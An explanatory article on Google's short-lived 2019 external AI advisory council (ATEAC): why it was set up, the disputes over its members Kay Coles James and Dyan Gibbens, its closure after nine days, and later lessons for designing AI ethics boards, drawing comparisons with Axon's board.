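# Google's 2019 external AI advisory council (ATEAC) and its dissolution

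## What was the council set up to do, and who sat on it?

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), eight people from outside the company who would advise it on hard questions about artificial intelligence. Four days later one of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not take part. Google employees meanwhile organised a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

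### From Project Maven to the AI Principles

The council grew out of an argument inside Google about military work. In 2017 the company became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Most of its staff did not know until the following year, when an employee wrote about the contract, without permission, on an internal social network (Kowitt, *Inside Google's Civil War*, 2019). Executives replied that Maven was defensive rather than offensive. Some workers still feared that the technology could make drone strikes more lethal and that other military deals would follow, and a group of them wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project. Kowitt reports that nearly 5,000 employees eventually signed the letter; VentureBeat (2019) put the figure at more than 4,000 and added that dozens had resigned.

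In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published the AI Principles, a set of rules for its AI work. At a conference later that year, Pichai played down the protest's influence, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum."

Google's original AI principles set out seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. Until it revised the principles in February 2025, Google also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The list did not exclude all military work,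 and Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Several of these rules call for judgment. Under the first exclusion, for instance, Google could still pursue a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles did not specify who would make that assessment.

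### The internal review that the council was to complement

In December 2018, six months after issuing its AI principles, Google described the process it had set up to review new projects, products and deals. Three groups took part. A "responsible innovation team" ran the process day to day and made the first assessment of each case. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical and product knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including any decision that affected several products.

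In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google wrote that the senior experts had the authority to make launch decisions. The same document describes the review of a research paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from much less data than usual. The reviewers weighed the system's value to people who had lost their voices against the risk that someone would use it to impersonate others or get past voice-based security. They allowed the paper to be published because the method needed better recordings than a stranger could collect from the internet, but Google decided not to release code that would let anyone train such a model on arbitrary recordings.

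By December 2018 the company had carried out more than 100 reviews, most of which found no conflict with the principles. In a few cases Google held something back. The one it named was a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let outside developers build face recognition into their own products. Google said it wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions" first.

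All three groups consisted of insiders. At the end of the December post, Google promised to complement them with an external advisory group of experts from a variety of disciplines, which became ATEAC.

Two of the members gave the clearest accounts of where the council's advice would have entered Google's process. The computer scientist De Kai wrote in *Raising AI* (2025) that the council was to bring voices from outside Google's "California culture bubble" to the company's own oversight boards, so that Google could better analyse the unintended consequences of its policy decisions. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and its ethics, wrote after the closure in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the company wanted members to "stress test" policy that its own staff had already worked out. On both accounts, the council would have advised on general policy after Google's employees had drafted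 it, and Google would still have made the decisions. Some of the press expected closer involvement. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) said that members would write reports with feedback on the company's AI projects, which is more than Google had announced.

Google had asked outsiders for advice before. By July 2014, the philosopher Luciano Floridi had joined a Google council on the right to be forgotten, the European rule that lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results about themselves (Oxford Internet Institute, *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council*, 2014). Floridi was also one of the eight members of the 2019 council.

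### The announcement and the members

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, presented the council at a conference in San Francisco and in a blog post the same day. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would consider some of the most complex challenges arising under Google's AI Principles, "like facial recognition and fairness in machine learning", and provide diverse perspectives to inform the company's work. He named eight members.

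| Member | Position in March 2019 | Field, as Google described it |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics and privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied and computational mathematics |
| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Natural language processing, music technology and machine learning |
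| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull | Industrial engineering and unmanned systems |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | Psychology and AI, AI ethics |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Public policy |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy and digital ethics |
| William Joseph Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Foreign policy and diplomacy |

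Five of the eight were academics, two ran think tanks and one ran a company. Walker's post described only Bryson and Floridi as specialists in ethics. Google also released fuller biographies, which show that some members had backgrounds in government and defence. Google (2019) introduced Burns as a former ambassador to Russia and deputy secretary of state, and James as a veteran of the administrations of both Presidents Bush. Gibbens had been an Air Force officer and had managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military drone. Her appointment drew objections because it came so soon after Maven, and James's drew objections because of her politics.

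The council would serve for 2019 and hold four meetings, starting in April. Members would speak for themselves, not for their institutions, and Walker encouraged them to share generally applicable lessons in their other work. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, and Walker did not mention any right for members to approve it or add a dissent. NDTV (2019), carrying a Reuters story, wrote that the report was due at the end of the year and that the recommendations were meant for other companies and researchers as well as for Google.

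De Kai says that Google appointed him "at zero salary". Bryson understood that one full day would be at least a quarter of the time Google expected from her, so the commitment was at most about four days in the year.

### How Google chose the members, and what they were to discuss first

Walker's post didn't explain how Google had picked these eight. The fullest explanation comes from Bryson, who asked her contacts at the company after the council had collapsed. They gave her four criteria. Google wanted people who knew things that nobody in-house knew, and it wanted diversity across broad spectrums, with no member representing a particular class of people. Members had to be forceful and critical, likely to say exactly what they thought whatever the consequences. But they also had to be able to sit at a table with people they disagreed with, listen, and change their minds.

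On the day of the announcement, Bryson had relayed a different reason. In a tweet that appears in The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019), she wrote that Google had told her it needed diversity "in order to be convincing to society broadly", and gave the Republican Party as her example. A company can want both good criticism and broad credibility, but a member picked for credibility would not necessarily be a good critic. Bryson's list of criteria is also second-hand, and she was a member who thought the closure was a loss. The list is evidence of what some Google employees later said the criteria were, but it cannot show how the company weighed them when it sent out the invitations.

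Going by their own accounts, the members played no part in choosing one another. Bryson mentions an email that "finally revealed" the other names, but she was too busy to look at it closely when it came. Floridi did not know in advance who the others would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). The two accounts are consistent if the email went out only after people had accepted.

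Bryson writes that Google planned for the members to spend an entire day at the first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition. The Google staff she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. She planned to ask them whether the policy covered only faces or also other ways a machine can learn about a person, such as posture, the sound of speech and laughter, the handling of a pen on a tablet, and written text. This was probably the same problem that had led Google to hold back its facial recognition API a few months before. If so, Google was consulting the council on an unsettled question that was delaying a product.

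Walker had made the plan sound more open. NDTV reported that he said on stage in San Francisco that Google wanted to meet the members and "see what agenda they want to set". The two statements can be reconciled, since Walker had already named facial recognition as a likely subject and the members might have chosen the topics of the three later meetings. But Google chose the first item, for which a policy had already been drafted, and it would have taken up one of the year's four meetings.

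### An ethics board, a watchdog or a group of advisers?

Reporters and members disagreed about what kind of body the council was. The Register called it an ethics advisory board, created to "oversee and implement" the AI Principles. MIT Technology Review called it an "independent council". AI Business (2019) went further, calling it an "independent watchdog" that would monitor Google's use of AI and keep it in line with the principles.

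Bryson and De Kai both reject this description. Bryson wrote that it was "an advanced technology external advisory council, not an ethics board" and that nobody had ever meant it to have executive control of Google. She defended its mixed membership by arguing that, if the purpose was to collect as many kinds of knowledge and experience as possible, not every member needed to know about ethics. De Kai objects in particular to the BBC, which he says described an independent oversight board. He writes that the council was never a governance board and had no oversight role, because Google had just spent six months building three levels of oversight of its own, separate from the council. He adds that the council was not independent, since Google had set it up.

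The two members are right that the council was only advisory. Walker wrote that it would "consider" challenges and provide perspectives, and neither his post nor the biographies gave it authority over any product or policy. James, whose politics were far from Bryson's, also later called it an advisory council in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019).

Although ATEAC could only advise, it was an "AI ethics board" in the broad sense that researchers use, which covers any group an organisation sets up to promote ethical conduct in its development or use of AI. De Kai himself calls it an "ethics advisory council". Google had tied the group to what Walker called an "ethical charter", which may explain why reporters called it an ethics board. Crediting the council with oversight and independence was the consequential mistake, because readers would then judge its members as people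 with a say over what Google built.

Google could have prevented some of this confusion. It did not identify in either of its two founding documents who had chosen the members or how. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, wondered in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* who within Google had helped decide whom to invite. Google also did not commit to following the council's recommendations, replying to them, or explaining itself when it decided otherwise.

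## Why did Google close the council after nine days?

When Google announced on 4 April 2019 that it was closing the council, it blamed "the current environment" without naming anyone or explaining in detail. By then, one of the eight members had withdrawn, another had publicly called for Kay Coles James to leave, and more than 2,300 employees had signed a letter asking Google to remove her.

### Acquisti's withdrawal

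Alessandro Acquisti was the first member to leave. On Saturday 30 March, four days after the announcement, he wrote on Twitter that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI but did not believe that the council was "the right forum" for him to do it. He did not name any other member, and he declined to comment further to Fortune (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Common Dreams (2019), a progressive news site, described his departure as one result of pressure on members to step down in protest. That may be right, but Acquisti did not give that reason, and he withdrew two days before the open letter against James appeared.

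Reporters also disagreed about whether he had resigned. Vox (quoted by Common Dreams) and the BBC (republished by Citi Newsroom) reported that he had, while Time and CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* reported that he had declined an invitation. Google had already published his name as a member. Either he had accepted and then changed his mind, or Google had announced him before he gave a final answer, and these reports don't show which.

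### The open letter and its signatures

On Monday 1 April, an employee group called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter on the blogging site Medium asking Google to remove James. The letter launched with 580 signatures, some from academics and others outside the company, according to an AFP report in Inquirer Technology, *Google workers want ultra-conservative off AI council* (2019). By 5:30 p.m. US Eastern time that day, MIT Technology Review counted 855 Google employees and 143 other people. CNN reported more than 900 employees by midday, which is hard to reconcile with the later count unless some of the 900 worked elsewhere.

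Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that the number of employees who had signed passed 1,000 the next day. When Google closed the council on 4 April, the organisers claimed signatures from over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters. Common Dreams put the number of employees at nearly 2,500, and KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* put it at more than 2,400. James later wrote of more than 2,500 signatures without separating employees from outsiders. These small differences probably arose because people counted at different times and did not all include the outsiders. By any of these counts, roughly half as many employees signed as had signed the letter against Project Maven the year before.

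### The case against James

The employees began with James's record, calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and pointing to several of her recent tweets. One was about the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. James called the bill "anything but equality" and predicted that it would force businesses and charities to close, bring politics into medical care, weaken the rights of parents and "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". The fullest text of the tweet is in *Kay Coles James*, an undated profile by the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD. CNN quoted the same phrases at the time, so the wording isn't in much doubt.

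That tweet shows that James opposed a law protecting transgender people and regarded transgender women as male. One of the people who drafted the letter told MIT Technology Review anonymously that James "denies trans people exist", which is a stronger claim than the tweet supports.

Her views on immigration are on record in two statements from mid-February, though the employees may not have had these in mind. On 14 February, in a statement from the Heritage Foundation (2019), she complained that a spending bill did not provide enough money to secure the southern border. A day later, in the Heritage Foundation's *Kay Coles James* (2019), she described "caravans of thousands of migrants" whose members, she said, meant to enter illegally or exploit a "broken asylum system". She also criticised President Trump's declaration of a national emergency at the border as a dangerous precedent for future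 administrations. She plainly took a hard line on the border and asylum, but she rejected her critics' label of "anti-immigrant".

The employees also listed AI systems that did not recognise transgender people, did not "hear" more feminine voices and did not "see" women of colour, along with systems used to increase police surveillance, profile immigrants and automate weapons. They argued that the most marginalised people faced the greatest risk in each case. The anonymous drafter added that AI fails for "exactly the populations" that Heritage's policies aimed to harm.

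Google planned for the council to start with face recognition, and MIT Technology Review noted that some AI systems had been shown to misidentify transgender people. A member's attitude towards transgender people could therefore affect her advice. But the employees were inferring James's advice from her politics, and none of the press reports cites anything she had said about AI.

According to Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role*, the employees also wrote that the person who appointed James had defended the choice, apparently in private, as adding "diversity of thought". They called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity" and argued that Google endorsed her views by appointing her, because it implied that hers was "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion in its decision making".

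The signatories wanted James removed and representatives of vulnerable communities put at the centre of decisions about AI. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking the company to involve marginalised people and its own employees in discussions of AI, and that Google had done the opposite. Some protesters also connected the appointment to how Google treated its staff. One organiser, an engineer, told CNN that they "used to really feel that Google had the backs of trans employees" but now doubted it.

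### The objection to Gibbens, and a theory about Google's motives

Dyan Gibbens drew a separate complaint because she ran Trumbull, which MIT Technology Review described as a developer of autonomous systems for the defence industry. Google's Maven contract had ended only that March, and Vox wrote that her inclusion "reopened old divisions in the company" over military uses of its AI. The open letter, however, called only for James's removal.

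People objected to Gibbens because she headed a defence supplier, and the press reports quote no offensive remark by her. Google's AI Principles allowed some military work, and someone with inside knowledge of military drones could have helped the company decide which work to accept. But the head of a defence supplier has a commercial interest in that decision.

MIT Technology Review speculated that Google may have created the council, and included James and Gibbens, to appease its right-wing critics. Its evidence was that Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and that Trump afterwards tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military" and that they had discussed "political fairness". James's account is compatible with this theory. She wrote that Heritage was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, and that the invitation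 had reassured her. But it could have reassured her whatever Google intended. When Google announced the council, Bryson passed on the explanation that it needed diversity to convince society broadly, which would account for James's appointment just as well.

### The members who stayed

Vox reported that some of the remaining members were "swamped with demands" to justify staying. Joanna Bryson replied to critics that she knew worse about another member. It was an odd defence, since it cast suspicion on colleagues she did not name.

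Bryson had a better argument for including James. She told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to persuade James of her own view if they had met at Google. After the closure, she wrote that someone could think it wrong to promote "agendas of hate" and still think that including James might be the least bad option for a body that wanted global influence.

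Luciano Floridi agreed with the protesters that James should not be on the council, but like Bryson he favoured staying on it himself. On Wednesday 3 April (the date is from Business Insider), he wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice was "a grave error". His statement appears in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), by a writer who had signed the open letter. Floridi thought Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views in a broader context". He had personally recommended that the company remove James, and he hoped she would resign.

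If neither happened, Floridi wrote, the question was what moral stance to take. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) quotes his answer from a blog post. He still thought the council was a good idea, and since Google had asked for his advice as well as James's, he would "double" his efforts to support reason, tolerance and respect for human diversity. He accepted that he might have to resign later if he made no difference, but he was not convinced that he should do so "before even trying". Google closed the council the next day.

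### "Back to the drawing board"

Google seems at first to have planned to keep James despite the protest. Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) cited a source who had earlier said that the company would hold firm. On 4 April Vox reported that Google had ended the council, and the company confirmed it in a statement. Google said it had become clear that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", so it was "ending the council and going back to the drawing board". It promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

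Google added the same words to the top of Walker's original announcement and left the list of eight members, including Acquisti, underneath. In the statement, Google did not mention James, the letter or Acquisti's withdrawal. "The current environment" could refer to the petition, the press coverage or the quarrel among the members.

Employees had asked Google to remove only James, but it dissolved the entire eight-member council. A plausible reason is that this let the company avoid taking a side. Removing James would have meant conceding that her views disqualified her, when conservatives already suspected Google of bias. Keeping her would have meant overruling thousands of its own staff and at least one other council member. This explanation is inferred from the choices Google faced, and the company has not confirmed it.

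Bryson complained about this silence. She wrote on Twitter that she had been waiting to see whether Google would stand by what was presumably a careful decision or correct it. People had told her that the company "would actually just bail", which she had found incredible. She had assumed that Google had some process for explaining or improving its decisions, and she now accepted that those who called her naive had been right. She told Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". When Business Insider asked the company about her criticism, a spokesman sent the closing statement again.

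The organisers treated the closure as a victory, tweeting, "ATEAC is over, and we did this together." Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee, said she was honoured to have worked with people who wanted no "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". "Ethics washing" is critics' term for using ethical principles or boards to improve a company's image without changing what it does. Whittaker had publicly called James's inclusion "appalling", according to the AI Now Institute's website.

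### What James, Bryson and De Kai said afterwards

James replied in the Washington Post a week later. She wrote that she had joined the council to offer a conservative's perspective and to test her thinking against people who might disagree with her, and that Google had instead given in to "the mentality of a rage mob". She was a 69-year-old Black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. In 1961, at twelve, she was one of about two dozen Black children who integrated a white junior high school in Richmond, where pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that the Google employees' hostility reminded her of that experience. She also asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against anti-business policies from the left.

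James's best point is that the other members lost the chance to question her. She acknowledged that they might see a contradiction between her policy views and what she called her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family", and she said she would have welcomed the conversation. But she did not address the employees' argument. She described them as alarmed by the prospect of "a conservative", when the anonymous drafter had said that she was more than just a conservative voice. The article doesn't mention the Equality Act or what she would have advised on face recognition.

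Because the council never met, Bryson wrote, Google presumably still had a face recognition policy that no outsiders had tested. Everyone would be "less safe next month" as a result, especially people in the disadvantaged communities on whose behalf the protesters had objected. Her argument assumes that Google would have changed its policy after a single day of discussion with advisers it was free to ignore. She also conceded that nobody would ever know whether the members could have agreed on anything.

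In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that President Biden had made William Burns, another of the eight members, head of the CIA. She also quoted an account of how conservatives and Trump allies had criticised Heritage's positions under James, and noted that James's successor, Kevin Roberts, seemed to have been in charge when Heritage wrote Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump administration. Bryson draws no conclusion, but she apparently means that James was more moderate than her critics supposed. If so, James was a better choice for a conservative voice than she had seemed, but that has no bearing on whether her record on transgender people should have ruled her out.

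In *Fear and AI*, an excerpt from his 2025 book, De Kai blames fear on every side. He says Google employees feared for their diversity values, conservative communities for their traditional ways of life, and LGBTQ people for their safety and their families. He thinks AI-driven social media amplified these fears and spread misinformation that "whipped even Google's own employees into a frenzy".

De Kai's main example of misinformation is a BBC article that described the council as an independent oversight body. The article is dated 5 April, the day after the closure, so it cannot have driven support for the petition. Other outlets had made similar mistakes earlier, however, and the signatories themselves wrote as though James would take part in Google's "decision making", which was more than the council was meant to do. De Kai is right that they overstated its power, but James's tweet was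 real, and an accurate description of the council would not have answered their objection to it.

### Does a seat on the council endorse the person in it?

The protesters thought Google had endorsed James's views by appointing her, while Bryson and James thought it had only arranged to hear them. They disagreed partly because "endorse" has two meanings. Google did not adopt James's opinions by inviting her. Walker had written that members represented their individual perspectives, and a company that picks eight people to disagree with one another cannot agree with them all. But the employees made a narrower claim, that Google had treated her perspective as valid and worth including. Google did do that, and publicly, in a post where Walker wrote that the company was "honored" to announce the members.

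Google could have heard from James without giving her a seat, by asking Heritage for written comments or inviting her to a single session on a particular policy. A public appointment also adds prestige, which was part of the purpose if Google wanted the council to convince society broadly. Members lend their reputations to the company, and Google could hardly deny that choosing them raised their standing in return. One employee had made the same objection on an internal message board, writing that James did not deserve "a Google-legitimized platform".

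Bryson's argument is strongest on the quality of the advice. If a face recognition policy has to work in a country where many people share James's views, its authors should know how those people will react, and an adviser who holds those views can tell them. By the same reasoning, they should also hear from the people on whom the technology might be used. Walker did not present any member in his announcement as bringing the experience of transgender people or immigrants, and Bryson's contacts at Google said that no member was meant to represent a particular class. So Google would have heard James's view of these groups with no assurance that anyone on the council could answer from experience. Google could have met much of that objection by adding members, without removing anyone.

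### Whittaker's claim of retaliation

The dispute inside Google continued after the council closed. On 22 April, Whittaker and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused the company of retaliating against them for organising staff protests, in an internal letter that ten other employees also signed. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes the letter, which Fortune obtained. Whittaker wrote that, after Google announced the end of the council, she was told that her role would change dramatically and that, to stay at the company, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation she had co-founded.

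Stapleton and Whittaker had both helped organise the previous November's walkout, in which some 20,000 employees protested against Google's handling of sexual harassment. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she was told she would be demoted, and that Google reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer.

Google denied the accusation. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company prohibits retaliation and investigates all allegations, that it regularly reassigns employees or reorganises teams as the business requires, and that "there has been no retaliation here". The timing Whittaker describes suggests retaliation, but she had been a prominent critic of the company for months, so even if Google did punish her, it may not have been for her part in the campaign against the council.

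## What lessons were drawn about designing an ethics board?

After Google closed the council, MIT Technology Review asked 14 people who work on AI, technology or ethics what had gone wrong. Most blamed the way Google had set it up: how it picked the members, what expertise they had, how little power they had or how rarely they would meet. A few doubted that any board run by a company could do much good. Some of these faults contributed to the council's closure, while others would have mattered only if it had met.

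### How Google picked the members

Rashida Richardson, policy research director at the AI Now Institute, argued that companies should share the criteria they use to choose an ethics board, because the public otherwise cannot tell whether it is a "moral compass" or a "rubber stamp". Irina Raicu complained that Google had announced the council without giving its criteria and had said very little about what it hoped the council would achieve. She thought the discussion that followed might have been different if Google had given more context.

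Publishing the selection criteria might have helped, but the one reason employees heard made things worse. They had been told that James added "diversity of thought", and they quoted this in their letter as a further grievance. Publishing criteria probably helps most before a company sends out invitations, when people can argue about whether a council needs a conservative without arguing about a particular person such as James.

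Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, which promotes diversity in technology companies, called it "a huge mistake" not to tell the members who they would be working with. She added that people should look into a group before joining, since they can often change who is in it just by asking. Floridi's case supports her point, since he recommended that Google remove James once he knew she was a member. If Google had circulated the names first, it would have heard his objection in private and could have changed the list without publicly reversing itself.

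### Ethicists, or people affected by AI?

Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, thought Google had simply asked some important people it knew to join. He wanted "actual ethicists" on the council, with professional training in ethical theory and its applications. Google's council had only one philosopher, and he argued that people would be alarmed if a company set up a council on AI law with only one lawyer.

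Bryson replied that the council was not an ethics board and did not need every member to know about ethics. That is reasonable for a group whose first task was to find flaws in a face recognition policy. Lin's comparison suggests a different gap, since Google did not list law as any member's field. Still, the shortage of ethicists had little to do with the collapse, because the employees who signed the letter objected to James's views and would not have been reassured by a second philosopher.

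Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, came closer to addressing their complaint. She wanted companies to consult people who are "experts on their own lived experiences" as well as traditional experts, and she proposed that Google pay communities to review its products and services during development. That way, no one person would have to speak for all transgender people or all immigrants, as might happen on a council of eight. Bryson says that Google wanted members with different lived experiences, but Google decided which experiences counted.

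### Power and time

Sam Gregory, program director of the human rights organisation Witness, said that a board must have the authority to reject projects, and that Google should make this clear from the start. He wanted the board to work from international human rights law and to have no members with a record of discrimination. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, traced the problem to Google's AI Principles. People in universities, civil society and technology companies had told him that the principles were flexible enough for Google to avoid any real sacrifice, partly because it had not defined how it would enforce them. Like Gregory, he wanted a board with real powers, and he also wanted it to be accountable.

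Bryson pointed out that nobody meant the council to control Google, so the company did not break a promise. Critics could still complain that advice alone was too little. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, gave a reason why companies might prefer a board that only advises. Ethics can mean the daily work of finding and reducing harm, such as running a tool that detects bias, or it can mean deciding whether harm to a marginalised group is reason enough to drop a product line. Metcalf thought corporations were comfortable with the first and "terrified" of the second.

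Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products when companies develop software in short, continuous cycles. Kelsey Piper made a similar objection in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), calling a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position". She argued that four meetings were too few for members even to understand everything Google was doing, let alone give nuanced guidance on it.

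Bryson's account of the first meeting weakens this objection. A council that spends a full day on one draft policy does not need to understand all of Google, and it could have examined four policies in a year. But it would have seen only the policies Google brought to it. A company that wants outsiders to notice new problems needs something closer to the review boards that *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) recommends. The paper uses the collapse of Google's council as its opening example and proposes boards that would identify risks, write guidelines and keep monitoring the algorithms as they change.

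Piper also suggested a board that would have no veto but would meet more often, involve more people with a stake in the outcome, and make specific recommendations in public. Google would then say whether it had followed them, and why. The company would still make every decision, but people would notice if it ignored the board's advice. Google could have adopted this reporting rule without otherwise changing the council.

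### Was the council ethics washing?

A day before the closure, Vox's *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019) expressed doubt that Google would use the panel for guidance on internal matters at all. It added, "What it definitely will be used for is PR," a charge known as ethics washing.

The charge has two parts, a motive and a lack of effect, and nobody can check the second because the council never met. The evidence on motive points both ways. Google reportedly told Bryson that it needed diversity to convince society broadly, which is a concern about image. But it also planned to have the members spend a whole day testing its draft policy on face recognition, a technology that worried some of its own staff. It had little reason to do that if it wanted only their names.

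An ethics board can be ineffective even if the company that created it is sincere. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions, because it lacks authority or because competition shortens the time for review. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and reports of disputes, so it can describe this pattern but cannot show that competition causes it. Google's council faced the same risk from the start, because nothing Google announced would have stopped a product team with a deadline from ignoring the council's advice.

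Two of the people MIT Technology Review asked went further. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that serving on an ethics board is nobody's day job, and that such boards offer insight at best and "cover" at worst. She wanted to strengthen companies' antagonists instead. The technology writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any advisory panel, however it was set up, standing in the way of what the market demands. If they are right, better criteria and more meetings would not have helped much.

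### Five design choices, applied to the council

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company faces when it creates an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper judges each option by how much it would reduce risks from AI, and treats Google's council as one of the failures that made the subject worth studying.

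Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for an ethics board: advising the board of directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers. Google gave its council something like the job of interpreting principles, since members were to consider hard questions that arose under the AI Principles. It did not say whether they would see products before release or whether their advice would reach the board of directors. This vagueness contributed slightly to the council's collapse, because it made it easier for reporters to describe the council as a watchdog, which made James's appointment seem more important.

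An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that binds the company. An internal board is made up of employees, who know the company better, but senior managers can disband it whenever they like. Google's council had the weaknesses of both. Its members were outsiders who would have depended on Google for information, and Google announced no separate entity or contract to protect them. This structure allowed Google to respond to the protest, which had other causes, by closing the whole council with a short statement, apparently without asking the members.

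The choice of members did the most damage to Google's council. Schuett and colleagues cite it as an example of how a bad choice of first members can threaten a board's survival. They suggest that companies will often do better to have a special committee with the time and expertise make the first appointments. They also advise companies to consider how the public sees each candidate, since a highly controversial one may put others off and damage the board's credibility. They also want boards to be diverse and to represent historically marginalised communities adequately. Google risked making controversial appointments and still did not achieve that diversity and representation.

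One proposal for protecting a board's independence would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's charter. Under that rule, James would probably have kept her seat, because her critics objected to views she had stated publicly rather than her conduct as a member. Making members harder to remove therefore makes it more important for a company to hear objections before appointing them.

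Schuett and colleagues consider unpaid service reasonable for boards that require little time, and ATEAC would have required only about four days a year. By their standard, the lack of pay that Piper criticized was not a serious fault.

**Decision-making.** Google fixed the number of meetings and promised a report, but did not say whether members would vote, who would write the report, or whether members could call a meeting themselves. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that cannot meet at short notice cannot respond properly to an emergency. They have risks from AI in mind, but the council's emergency was a protest that began before its first meeting. The members had no chair or agreed way to confer that Google had announced, so they responded individually on Twitter and Facebook.

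Binding authority would not have prevented the council's dissolution, because employees who objected to James as an adviser would have objected more strongly if she had had a vote on whether Google could release a product. Gregory's two demands belong together because the more power a board has, the more its membership matters. The lack of authority would have limited the council later, if Google had disliked its advice.

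An ethics board may need money, information and outside experts. Google announced no budget for the council and no right for it to see documents or question staff. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can withhold, delay or misrepresent information, intentionally or not, and advise boards to cross-check what they are told. Bryson had wanted to ask what, if anything, Google had newly discovered about face recognition, and she would have had to rely on its answer. This weakness played no part in the council's closure, but it could have undermined the first meeting.

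### Axon: influence without power

Two other boards did meet, and their records help test these lessons. Most details in the table come from Schuett and colleagues.

| | Google's council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 11, 12 or 13, depending on the source | 22 |
| Meetings | Four planned for 2019 | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | One a year, plus special meetings and committees |
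| Pay | None | $5,000 a year, $5,000 per meeting and travel | Reportedly six figures |
| Authority | Advice | Advice | Binding decisions on content, advice on policy |

The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, also began amid controversy. Before its first meeting, in April 2018, more than 40 civil rights, technology, media and privacy groups wrote to the board about concerns including face recognition on body cameras, according to Fortune (2018). The following year the board advised against that use and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff.

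Axon's ethics board broke up in 2022. In May it voted 8–4 against a trial of a Taser that could be mounted on drones or robots. After a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, later that month, Axon announced it would develop the weapon for schools and other possible sites of mass shootings. The board had never evaluated that use, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, and nine of its 12 members resigned. Schuett and colleagues put the membership at 11 and Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) puts it at 13, but 12 matches the 8–4 vote. Schuett and colleagues also say the board lasted three years, though it was closer to four counting from its first meeting.

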